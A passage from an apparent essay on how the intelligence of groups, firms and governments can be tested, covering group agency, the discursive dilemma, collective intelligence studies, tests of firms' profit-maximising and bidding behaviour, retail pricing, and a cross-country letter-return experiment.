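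Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes almost exactly this case, since it requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" brings back some arbitrariness, because somebody has to decide which failures to overlook and how finely to divide the domains. A single test might reveal a weakness at "reading clocks", which would be trivial, or at "understanding pictures", which would not.

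Most of the comparisons people will want to make are harder. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we are much more likely to meet systems that far exceed us in many fields and fall behind in a few than a system that exceeds us in nearly all. A judge could establish that such a system was superhuman at proving theorems by checking its proofs, and at forecasting by waiting for the results. But whether she judged it more intelligent than a person overall would depend on how much she cared about the things it couldn't do.

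## Is a firm or a government one agent whose behaviour can be tested?

A tax office is harder to test than a chess player because it is less clear whose answers count. Its director, a clerk at the counter and the team that handles foreign property might give three different answers to the same question. Before scoring the office, a tester needs to know whether it answers as a single agent or is only several hundred people who work in the same building.

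### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is an organised collective that we can treat as having beliefs and goals of its own and acting on them. Building on his earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that an agent of any kind must meet:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its beliefs).
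- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its goals).
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A chain of bakeries might too. Its sales records show that the station shop sells out by nine, and its annual plan sets a profit target, so it sends more bread to the station. The records serve as beliefs and the plan as a goal, and the driver who delivers the extra loaves needn't know why the order went up.

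According to List, the people walking down a street are not a group agent. Neither are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a project, because even when they share an aim, each person is still acting individually. But members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about what it should do. A divided government is still an agent if we have to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

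Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which can serve as tests for telling a group agent from a mere collection of people:

1. *Purposive flexibility.* The group has purposes, and it changes its methods when circumstances change.
2. *Individual acquiescence.* Members go along with those purposes, including members who would have preferred others.
3. *Authorising a voice.* Members let some person or body speak for the group.
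4. *Constructing a voice.* They make sure that what it says is consistent enough to act on.
5. *A capacity for commitment.* The group can bind itself, for example by a contract, and other people can hold it to its word.

A bus queue fails these tests. If the bus doesn't come, each passenger makes her own arrangements, and nobody can promise anything on behalf of the queue. But if the passengers choose someone to hire a coach, agree to split the fare, and pay even when it costs more than they had hoped, they become something like a small, short-lived firm. Pettit counts states as group agents too.

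### Firms as a kind of artificial intelligence

List compares the Turing test with Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system by treating it as a rational agent. He expects the two to agree in most cases, so that something we can make good sense of as an agent will probably do well in an imitation game designed to test the relevant abilities, and vice versa. The game needn't involve conversation. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to pass for a car with a human driver in heavy traffic. For a firm, a judge might try to tell its bids at an auction from those of one shrewd buyer. List treats success as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent, which is the same modest claim that people make for behavioural tests in general.

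He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. Both kinds of system combine information from many sources and have to revise their beliefs when new information arrives. Rohit Parikh's term "social software" covers procedures, such as voting systems, that work like programs but run on people.

Unlike an AI system, which people design, a firm is made up of people with their own beliefs and goals. Somebody has to combine these into beliefs and goals for the whole firm, which is harder than it sounds.

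### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a cabinet of three ministers must decide whether to build a flood barrier. P is the claim that the river will flood the town, and Q is the claim that a barrier would hold the water back. The cabinet will build the barrier if it accepts "P and Q".

| | P | Q | P and Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
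| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent. But if the cabinet adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that the river will flood the town and that a barrier would stop the flood, while denying that both are true. An examiner who asked the cabinet these three questions would have to conclude that it couldn't follow a simple argument, although every minister could. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

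Changing how the votes are counted doesn't help if the cabinet must still take a view on every question, give all ministers equal weight, and treat all propositions alike. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the cabinet must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because it holds that P is false, that Q is false, and that both are true.

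List argues from results like this that a group cannot, in general, stay consistent if it settles each question only by what its members think about that question. It needs some other procedure, and there are several. If the ministers voted only on P and Q and deduced the rest, they would build the barrier. If they voted only on whether to build, they would not build it, and the cabinet would have no official view about floods. They could also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If they first rejected "P and Q" and then accepted P, they would have to reject Q, although most of them believe it. Or they could let Minister A decide everything, which would be consistent but would give B and C no say.

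The same three people, with the same opinions, will therefore build or not build depending on the procedure. An examiner who interviewed each of them thoroughly couldn't predict whether they would build without also asking how they decide together.

The group can even hold a view that every member rejects. For example, the ministers might consider a third claim, R, that the country can afford the barrier, and have a rule that they will build only if all three claims are true.

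| | P | Q | R | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three ministers vote on each of the three claims and deduce the conclusion from the results, the cabinet will build a barrier that all of them privately consider a mistake. Anyone trying to predict whether the cabinet will start buying land should go by its collective view and ignore the ministers' private ones.

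### Are there only the members' minds?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Robert Rupert doubts that groups have cognitive states, the states that produce intelligent behaviour. He argues that, without some independent reason to believe in such states, we should believe in them only if they explain something that the members' own states don't. He considers the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". We don't need this intention to explain why a woman called Sally has received a job offer, a key to an office and a salary, once we know what the people involved thought and did. A committee voted to hire her, someone posted the letter, and someone else arranged the payments.

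Rupert accepts that the sentence about Microsoft may be true. It could be true because of facts about individual employees, without Microsoft itself having an intention. In the same way, it is true that the average American family had about 3.14 members in 2000, although no actual family did.

He finds the same pattern in animals. If one site has 80 per cent of the food and another has 20 per cent, a flock will often divide itself in roughly those proportions. The flock as a whole doesn't have to work anything out to do this, although the split looks like a clever way to use the food efficiently. Each great tit divides its own visits in about the same way, so if there are a hundred of them, about eighty will be at the richer site at any time.

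Critics reply that this reasoning would also rule out individual minds, since neurons presumably explain everything a person does. Rupert answers that each of us has independent evidence of having a mind. He adds that replacing psychology with neuroscience would lose patterns that only psychology can describe, whereas explaining Microsoft by its employees replaces one psychological explanation with another. This seems a fair answer, but the flood barrier is a harder case for him than Sally's job. The ministers' opinions alone don't explain why the cabinet builds the barrier. Rupert could add that they all accept the voting procedure, which is also a fact about individuals. The explanation would then be complete, though part of it would describe how the cabinet is organised.

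In *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), Theiner, Allen and Goldstone claim that groups, as well as individuals, have some abilities such as solving problems and remembering. One of their examples is the network of trails that people wear into the grass between university buildings. Each walker wants a short route but also prefers ground that others have already flattened. Together they can produce a network that connects all the buildings with close to the least possible length of path, which is a hard mathematical problem that none of them was thinking about. Kirk Ludwig replies in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that several people brought about this result, and that we don't need to suppose the group was a further agent that did so. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he similarly argues that talk about what a company does is really about people acting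 in roles that others accept.

Ludwig is right about the lawn. In the simulations he describes, the walkers found the shortest network only when trails were easy to see and faded quickly. When the trails were fainter or lasted longer, other networks formed, and nothing in the model corrected them, because the walkers had no common aim of keeping the network short.

Companies often correct for changes of this sort, and this is the basis of the best reply to the sceptics. List points out that economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, with the same models of rational choice that they use for individuals. They have modelled the Cold War, for example, as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. He argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it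 is one, much as we believe in gravity because we need it in physics. If a government taxes sugary drinks, we can predict that manufacturers will use less sugar, even if we don't know who runs them. The prediction will probably still hold if all their managers retire next year.

The sceptic can still say that treating an organisation as an agent is only a convenient shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut fails because members can manipulate the procedure. In the first version of the flood case, Minister B believes that the river will flood but opposes the barrier. If the cabinet votes on P and Q and deduces the rest, she can stop the barrier by falsely voting "no" on P. The cabinet will then officially believe that the town is safe, though two of its three members think otherwise, and we could predict this only if we knew B's plan. Treating an organisation as an agent works best when its conduct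 stays much the same despite changes of staff and members' private schemes. A well-run tax office probably meets this condition better than a quarrelling coalition.

Rupert leaves open whether groups have minds. His earlier *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005) described his doubts as challenges that advocates of group minds might be able to overcome. We can test a group's behaviour without settling that question. Even if "the office understood the widow's case" is shorthand for facts about its staff, the office still decides a certain proportion of such cases correctly, and we can still find out whether it will do as well with unfamiliar ones. The test requires only that the group be organised and lasting enough for its current results to be evidence of how it will perform later.

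The test also doesn't require the office to be conscious. Rupert sets consciousness aside because few people think groups have it, so relying on it would have made his case too easy. List's three conditions don't mention experience.

### Where does the firm end?

A firm's work often depends on things it doesn't own and people it doesn't employ. A small company may win a difficult lawsuit through an outside barrister, keep its accounts with rented software and get its strategy from consultants. A government relies on advisers and contractors too. It also contains ministries and agencies that could be agents themselves, so testing the tax office doesn't test the government as a whole.

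As with GPT-6 Astra and its harnesses, the examiner has to say exactly what is being tested. If the question is how well the company will handle next year's lawsuits, the test should include whatever the company can count on having then. That includes the barrister if she is on a long contract, but not if she took the case as a favour.

An examiner who wants to know which of two companies is better organised should try to give both the same help. If one company answers every question by copying it into a language model that anyone can rent, its answers may be excellent, but its rival could match them by renting the same model. The examiner could give both companies the model and see which uses it better, or take it away from both. Each company should keep its own files and staff.

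### Who gave the answer?

An official who answers the examiner's question may be giving the office's view or his own. Members can authorise someone to speak for the group, as Pettit's third element requires, and the group is then committed to what he says even if he doesn't believe it. In the second flood case, a minister who announced that the barrier was necessary, effective and affordable would be reporting the cabinet's view correctly, even if he thought it was mistaken.

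An off-the-cuff answer from a clerk is much weaker evidence about the office. The examiner can put the same case to several officials, on different days and through different channels. If they all reach the same sound decision by following the office's procedures, the procedures are probably part of the reason. If the answer depends on which official she asks, she has been testing individual officials. For a hard case, she should give the office its usual time and let it pass the file to whoever usually handles it, because demanding an instant reply would prevent most of the organisation from taking part.

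Spokespeople can also be wrong about their own organisations, as Claude was about how it did sums. A press officer may describe a careful consultation when the decision was really made in an informal chat, so it is safer to watch what the organisation does. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, and List reports that the inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. An observer would have learned more about how well that company managed safety by watching its crews prepare to sail than by asking head office for the rules.

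### Whose success is it?

Suppose a firm forwards every difficult question to one brilliant analyst and sends back whatever she writes. The firm is like Jones, who did well against two grandmasters by relaying their moves to each other. It will do well as long as the analyst stays, but it can't do better than she would alone, so an examiner couldn't tell from its success whether organisations can be more intelligent than people.

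The comparison is not exact, because Jones's grandmasters were his opponents, while the analyst is part of the firm. But the analyst can answer the questions alone, and the rest of the firm only carries messages. This weakens the argument, modelled on the systems reply to Searle, that the firm can answer the questions because it contains somebody who can. The systems reply was about a man who didn't understand Chinese and a system that perhaps did.

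How much the organisation itself contributes depends on the task. Ludwig uses a classification from the 1960s that distinguishes five ways of working together.

| Type of task | Example | What success mainly depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | Staff process credit-card applications separately | The total of everyone's work |
| Compensatory | A firm averages its brokers' forecasts | Whether their errors cancel out |
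| Conjunctive | A team climbs a mountain | The weakest member |
| Disjunctive | A group enters the best of its members' designs | The best member, and the choice of design |
| Complementary | A research team divides up a complex problem | How well the parts fit together |

Organisation may add very little in additive tasks. A hundred clerks process more applications than one clerk, but they don't necessarily handle any of them better.

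A firm succeeds at a disjunctive task only if at least one employee finds the right answer and someone recognises it. If ten engineers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 89 per cent of the time. A firm that can always tell which solution works will succeed 89 per cent of the time, while a firm that picks one of the ten proposals at random will succeed only 20 per cent of the time. The two firms have equally able engineers, so the difference comes entirely from how they choose.

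A group can also be right more often than any of its members by voting. If three ministers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. With eleven ministers, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The benefit disappears if they all read the same misleading report, because they will tend to be wrong together. Having ministers write down their opinions before they hear one another's may help to preserve the benefit.

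Organisation can help most with complementary tasks, and Ludwig notes that most problem-solving in organisations is of this type. No single person knows how to make every part of an airliner, so the manufacturer's success depends on dividing the work so that each team can do its share, and on noticing early when one team's wing design won't fit another team's fuselage.

An examiner can test how much the organisation contributes by changing its people. She could replace the star analyst with someone competent but ordinary and then set new problems. If the firm still does well, its training, records and checks probably explain much of its success. If it does much worse, and the analyst does just as well at her next firm, the success was mostly due to the analyst. The examiner could also compare the firm with its best member working alone, and with the same people working without its procedures,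 allowing each the same time and tools. If the firm does better than both, its organisation has added something. It may also do worse than its best member, for example when a committee talks her out of the right answer.

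## How have groups and firms been tested, and how did they do?

In *Organizations would not pass the Turing test*, Lemire (2012) complains that corporations and governments make people sign forms, react slowly, and apologise only after days of talks with lawyers. He says no sane human behaves like this, and concludes that no organisation could ever convince you it was a person.

Most organisations would probably fail the test, but this would reveal more about how they communicate than how intelligent they are. A bank that takes a week to answer a complaint may be finding out what happened, which nobody could do in the few seconds between chat messages. Lemire assumes that anything that passes for human is probably at least as smart as a human, but this doesn't imply that anything that fails is less smart. A pass would be no more informative, because the bank could have its friendliest employee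 type the replies. The judge would correctly decide that he was talking to a human, but would learn nothing about the bank.

Another proposal drops the imitation and compares two organisations with each other. No examiner could write questions about everything a firm may face, so the business environment supplies them in the form of new laws, technologies and competitors. The judge records how each firm's information systems respond.

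If the price of fuel doubled, a judge could compare two airlines by how soon each one noticed and what it did about its fares and routes. This comes much closer to measuring intelligence than small talk does, and it doesn't favour whichever airline sounds more human. But the two airlines may not face equally hard tests. One may happen to have fixed its fuel price a year earlier, or have no competitors on its best routes. Watching the firms' information systems isn't enough either, since a firm could log the price rise within minutes and then do nothing sensible about it. Researchers have got further by setting the tasks themselves, or by studying markets in which they could work out what each firm should have done.

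### A general ability in small groups

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman documented in 1904. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the single score that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people across all the tasks. In intelligence tests, this score, called the first factor, usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences.

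Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. Each person first took an individual intelligence test. The groups then solved visual puzzles, typed text, planned a shopping trip, made moral judgements and brainstormed. Finally, each group played draughts against a computer.

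Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, although the average correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first factor, which Woolley and colleagues called collective intelligence, or *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups, and the next for 18 per cent.

The 43 per cent is an average over five tasks, and the figure varied widely between them. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* gives the share of the differences in scores on that task that *c* accounts for.

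| Group task | Correlation with *c* | Share accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

Even if the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for at least 20 per cent of the differences in scores, because it can always match one task out of five. The draughts games are better evidence, since they weren't used to calculate *c*. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its draughts score, so it accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences in those scores. The members' average intelligence correlated with the draughts score at only 0.18, and the cleverest member's intelligence at 0.13. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

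A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, gave similar results. The first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the differences. This time the final task was an architectural design problem, which 63 other people also attempted alone. Intelligence helped predict how well those people did, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not predict how well the group did.

With both studies combined, *c* correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with their highest individual score (0.19). Three other factors correlated more strongly. Groups did better if their members were good at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes (0.26) and if they included more women (0.23), apparently in large part because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Groups did worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Motivation, satisfaction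 and group cohesion made no clear difference.

These results suggest that a group's ability could depend more on how its members work together than on how clever they are. If so, they partly answer the question of who deserves the credit for a firm's success. But the evidence that members' intelligence matters so little is weaker than it looks. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that three earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.28. A study of 40 groups would fail to detect a true correlation of that size more than half the time.

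### Does the general factor hold up?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found the evidence for *c* generally weak. They noted that *c* explains little of the variation on many of the tasks, as the figures for brainstorming and moral reasoning illustrate. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. If five groups out of forty make little effort, they will do badly on every task, and this alone will make scores on the tasks correlate. A group with one very able member may also do well on every task because that person keeps finding the answers.

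Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Crede and Howardson had misread the evidence, and that the data did not support their explanation, which relied on effort and individual ability. Effort matters in any behavioural test of a group, because a bored group doesn't show what it can do.

Studies disagree more sharply about how much individual ability matters. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, gave similar tests to groups and concluded that the members' intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If they are right, *c* mostly reflects individual intelligence. This figure is hard to reconcile with Woolley and colleagues' correlation of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 per cent.

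The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, followed by its members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Members' skill therefore has a larger role in this account than it had in 2010.

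Riedl and colleagues, however, used only studies from their own research programme, and results seem to depend on who ran the study. When Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples of groups in 2021, they found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed partly or completely. The finding is therefore not yet secure, though the number of tasks may explain the difference. The independent teams set their groups only three or five tasks, while the original team usually set at least six, and a general ability is harder to detect with fewer tasks.

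Rowe and colleagues also pooled the studies that used *c* to predict performance on a separate task. Across 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26, half that found in the draughts games, so *c* accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. In a smaller set of 366 groups, members' average intelligence had almost no correlation with performance (0.06), which supports Woolley and colleagues and conflicts with the earlier meta-analyses. About four-fifths of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

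Later work has moved away from treating collective intelligence as a single ability. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 university students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They interpret these as a group's stock of knowledge, which helps with vocabulary, and its ability to solve unfamiliar problems. With so few groups, the result is only suggestive. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, went back to the 22 studies and now divide collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning. Their model fits best in established groups, whose members have had time to learn who knows what and who should do which job.

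The kind of task may matter most. Rowe, Hattie and Munro describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and arithmetic, but several factors for tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. Most of a board of directors' work is of the second kind. A company that chose its directors by having them solve puzzles together would be assuming that success at puzzles predicts success at board work, which nobody has established.

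### Are groups better than individuals?

A group with a high *c* does better than other groups, but it may still do worse than one clever person. AI Impacts surveys several older experiments that compared groups with individuals directly. In 1932, Shaw gave reasoning problems to people working alone and to groups of four. On problems that anyone solved, the groups succeeded much more often. Even on two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

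In 1938, Thorndike found that groups did better than individuals at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. A group solving a crossword can divide up the clues and check each answer against the letters that cross it, but several people may get in each other's way when making one, because the whole grid has to fit together.

These experiments mostly favour groups, but a group of four uses four people's time, so it would be fairer to compare it with the best of four people working separately. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 twenty-questions experiments, pairs did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

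### Testing a firm by its own choices

Large firms can't be tested in a laboratory, but many of their choices leave records of prices and quantities. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to use such records to test whether a firm maximises its profit. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the formula that connects the firm's inputs with its output, or know anything about how its managers think.

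The test compares the plans a firm chose in different years. If the firm maximises profit, the plan it chose each year must earn at least as much at that year's prices as any plan it chose in another year. Suppose that in year 1 a firm's product sells at 10 and its raw material costs 4. The firm makes 10 units from 15 units of material and earns 100 − 60 = 40. In year 2 the material costs 7, and the firm makes 8 units from 8 units of material. We can work out what each plan would have earned at each year's prices.

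| | 10 units from 15 of material (chosen in year 1) | 8 units from 8 of material (chosen in year 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At year-1 prices | 40 | 48 |
| At year-2 prices | −5 | 24 |

The firm chose well in year 2. In year 1 it earned 40, but the other plan would have earned 48, so if that plan was available then, the firm did not maximise its profit.

That proviso can be hard to check. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, notes that if most of the plans a firm seems to have missed are ones it adopted later, the firm may have been learning, or its technology may have improved. The firm in the example fits this pattern, since it may not have known in year 1 how to make 8 units of output from 8 units of material. A firm would be harder to excuse if it dropped a profitable plan and then did worse at the new prices than the old plan would have done.

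No real firm maximises profit exactly, so Varian also proposes measuring how large a firm's mistake is, not just whether it made one. The firm in the example could have earned 48 instead of 40, or 20 per cent more. He suggests 5 per cent as a reasonable limit for calling a firm more or less an optimiser, though he says the right limit depends on the problem.

A related test is only whether the firm could have produced at least as much for less money. The firm in the example passes, because its cheaper plan made only 8 units and so isn't evidence that it could have made 10 for less. The cost test suits organisations that can't choose how much to produce, such as a hospital that must treat whoever arrives.

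A firm that repeated the same plan every year would pass Varian's profit test, however much prices moved, because the tester would have no other plan to compare it with. A firm that chose at random might also pass a short test. If it tossed a coin each year to choose between two plans, each better at one of two sets of prices, it would have a 3 in 4 chance of passing over two years, one with each set of prices, because it would fail only by picking the worse plan both times. Over ten years in which both sets of prices occurred, its chance would fall to 3 in 1,024. Passing over a long record of varied prices and plans is therefore good evidence that a firm responds sensibly to its circumstances. It isn't evidence that the firm has found the best possible plan, because the tester compares the firm's plans only with each other.

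A firm may also fail a test only because it has a different goal. The owner of a family firm, for instance, may keep employees she doesn't need because she promised their parents she would.

### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, judged firms against a much stronger standard than their own past choices. They studied an auction in which Texas generating firms offered to increase or cut their electricity supply at short notice. Most of the state's electricity was traded through private contracts. The auction handled the remaining 2 to 5 per cent, which the grid operator needed to match supply with demand when, for example, the day was hotter than expected.

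Each firm submitted a schedule saying how much it would supply at each price. The operator added up the schedules and found the price at which supply met demand, and every successful seller got that price. A firm that offers more electricity sells more but pushes the price down, so it has to weigh the extra sales against the lower price. Suppose a firm can generate power for $20 a unit. If it offers very little, it might sell 10 units at $30 and make a profit of $100. If it offers more, it might sell 50 units at $27 and make a profit of $350.

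Hortaçsu and Puller could work out the best schedule because they had detailed data on each firm's costs and on everyone's bids. They didn't know how much each firm had already promised to supply under its private contracts, so they inferred it from the bids. A firm that has more power than it has promised wants to sell at a price above its cost, while one that has less wants to buy at a price below its cost. The point where a firm's bids cross its costs therefore shows how much it has promised. This assumes only that the firm knows whether it is buying or selling.

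They looked at early evening auctions on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003, leaving out times when congested power lines split the state into separate markets. Firms with a lot at stake made bids close to those that would have maximised their profit. Smaller firms asked for prices that rose much too steeply with quantity, so they sold little even when selling more would have been profitable. On a scale where 0 is what a firm would have earned by staying out of the auction and 100 is what it would have earned with the best bids, West Texas Utilities, which owned 2 per cent of the state's generating capacity, and Central Power and Light, which owned 7 per cent, both scored 8.

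Because the best bid might be obvious only in hindsight, Hortaçsu and Puller also tested bids based on information the firms had at the time. Every trader could see the market's combined supply schedule with a two-day delay and work out roughly how rivals were behaving. This is close to a direct test of instrumental efficiency, in which two economists tried to find a better way to reach the firm's goal. The small firms were not efficient relative to the economists.

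Small firms improved by about 10 per cent a year. This slow progress may have been sensible, because a good trading desk costs money. If better bidding would earn a small firm an extra $200,000 a year, but the people and software would cost $300,000, the firm would lose money by improving. Hortaçsu and Puller consider this the best explanation, and traders they interviewed agreed. If they are right, the small firms did only as much analysis as was worth paying for, and may have been capable of bidding a good deal better.

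Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2017), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, returned to the same market and explained the differences between firms with a model of how far each one thinks ahead. In such models, the simplest player ignores what rivals will do. A slightly better one assumes that its rivals are simple players, the next assumes that some of them have thought one step ahead, and so on. The model ranks firms by strategic ability using only their bids. A firm could still rank low either because it couldn't think any further ahead or because it had no reason to pay anyone to do so.

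### The same price in unlike shops

Cost is a weaker excuse for a large retail chain, which would need only a few analysts to set prices for hundreds of shops. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) used sales records to compare prices across the shops of American supermarket, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although incomes differed greatly between neighbourhoods and some shops faced more competition than others.

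A shop should charge less where customers are quicker to stop buying when prices rise. In a standard model, if raising the price by 1 per cent loses a shop *e* per cent of its sales, its most profitable price is its cost multiplied by *e* / (*e* − 1). A jar of coffee that costs the shop $2 should sell for $3 in a neighbourhood where *e* is 3, and for $4 where *e* is 2. A chain that charges $3.50 in both neighbourhoods is 50 cents above the best price in the first and 50 cents below it in the second.

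DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how sensitive customers were to price in each shop and found large differences between shops in the same chain. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million of profit a year by not adjusting its prices to each shop. Yet the differences in average prices between chains were broadly those that would maximise profit under the model. The chains apparently knew roughly what kind of customers they had but didn't apply the same reasoning to individual shops.

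People in the industry often explained this by managerial inertia or by concern for the brand. If managers simply never got round to changing the prices, the chains were making an expensive mistake that two outsiders could find. But if customers would have felt cheated and left when they discovered that they were paying a dollar more than people across town, the chains could not have earned part of the $16 million, and their pricing was more intelligent than it seemed. A chain could help to separate the two explanations by varying its prices in some regions for a few years and seeing whether customers stayed.

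### Traders who bid at random

In both the Texas auctions and the retail chains, firms earned less than they could have. Good results can be just as misleading about ability. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a simulated market with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs didn't remember anything, learn or try to make a profit. They only had to stay within their budgets, so no buyer could pay more than the goods were worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost.

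Suppose three buyers value an item at 100, 80 and 40, and three sellers can supply one each at a cost of 20, 50 and 90. The largest possible total gain from trade is 110, which is reached when the two buyers who value the item most buy from the two sellers with the lowest costs (180 in value minus 70 in cost). The price a buyer and seller agree on affects only how they divide the gain.

In Gode and Sunder's experiments, the random traders achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains, about as much as human traders did in the same markets. The rules explain most of this. A buyer who values the item at 40 can never bid more than 40, so it can trade only with the cheapest seller, and only if its random bid falls in the top half of its range. A buyer who values the item at 100 bids high more often and can trade with any of the three sellers. The pairs with the most to gain therefore tend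 to trade with each other, though no trader is looking for the best partner. Without the budget rule, the third buyer might pay the third seller 95 for an item it values at 40, and the trade would destroy 50 of value.

An observer who saw only how well the market had distributed the goods might have credited the traders with good judgement, though they had contributed almost nothing except their values and costs. Many firms operate under rules with a similar effect. They can learn roughly what to charge from competitors' prices, and those that keep losing money go bankrupt, some without ever understanding why. The survivors may look well run even if each of them chose its methods by accident and never changed them.

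An examiner can find out how much a firm itself contributes by comparing its earnings with what a random or passive firm would have earned under the same rules with the same costs. The scale for the Texas auctions sets zero at what a firm would have earned by not taking part. A firm's total profit from electricity might have looked respectable even if its bidding scored 8 out of 100.

Texas also shows that a market's rules can't always make up for poor choices. Some power came from expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle, partly because the large firms held back supply to raise the price, as profit-maximising firms with few rivals will. Hortaçsu and Puller were surprised to find that the small firms' overly steep bids caused more waste than the large firms' withholding. They suggested letting small firms combine their bidding operations, or replacing the auction with one that required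 less strategy from bidders.

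## How have governments been tested, and how did they do?

Economists could score a Texas electricity firm's bids because they knew the firm wanted profit. A government wants safe streets, low taxes, good hospitals and victory at the next election, and its citizens disagree about how much each should count. If one government halves burglary while hospital waiting lists double, and another does the reverse, an evaluator can't say which did better without taking a political side.

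Even a judge with firm political views would have few results by which to assess a government. An airline sets thousands of fares a week, but a country may fight one war in a generation, and the effects of a school reform may appear only after the ministers who planned it have retired. The judge also cannot find a second country that differs only in its government. North and South Korea come closer than most pairs because they shared a language and a history until 1945, but they have since had different allies and trading partners as well as different rulers.

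Many comparisons of governments rely on surveys of citizens, business people or experts. As Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) point out in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, the answers combine views of a government's policies, its corruption and how well it does its work. A factory owner who hates a new tax may give a low mark to an office that collects it quickly and correctly. Researchers have got clearer results from narrower questions, such as how well governments do one simple job they have all agreed to do.

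### Ten letters to every country

Between December 2010 and February 2011, Chong and colleagues posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. They addressed each letter to a real city, with a real postcode where possible, but invented the business and the street, naming the street after a Nobel laureate in economics or a famous composer. If the street had been real, a postman might have delivered the letter to whoever lived there, and they couldn't have told whether he had delivered it or thrown it away. Each envelope carried a request to return the letter to an address in New Hampshire, and held only a single sheet of paper so that there was nothing worth stealing.

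All 159 countries subscribe to an international convention that requires them to return such letters within a month, at the expense of the country that sent them. Every post office therefore had the same task and instructions. The people handling the letters didn't know they were being tested, so they couldn't prepare.

About 59 per cent of the letters came back in the year or so that the researchers waited.

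| Countries by income | Letters returned | Returned within three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 85% | 60% |
| Upper middle | 67% | 43% |
| Lower middle | 56% | 30% |
| Low | 32% | 9% |

Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, including Canada, Norway and Japan, but also Uruguay and Algeria. Sixteen countries, including Russia and Egypt, returned none. The Czech Republic returned all ten in an average of 52 days. The United Kingdom returned nine, only two of them within three months, according to the full list published by Chong and colleagues.

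Ten letters are too few to rank countries finely. A post office that returns 80 per cent of letters will return all ten about 11 per cent of the time, so the difference between Canada's ten and Britain's nine means very little. A score of zero is more informative, because a post office that returns 25 per cent of letters will return none of the ten only about 6 per cent of the time.

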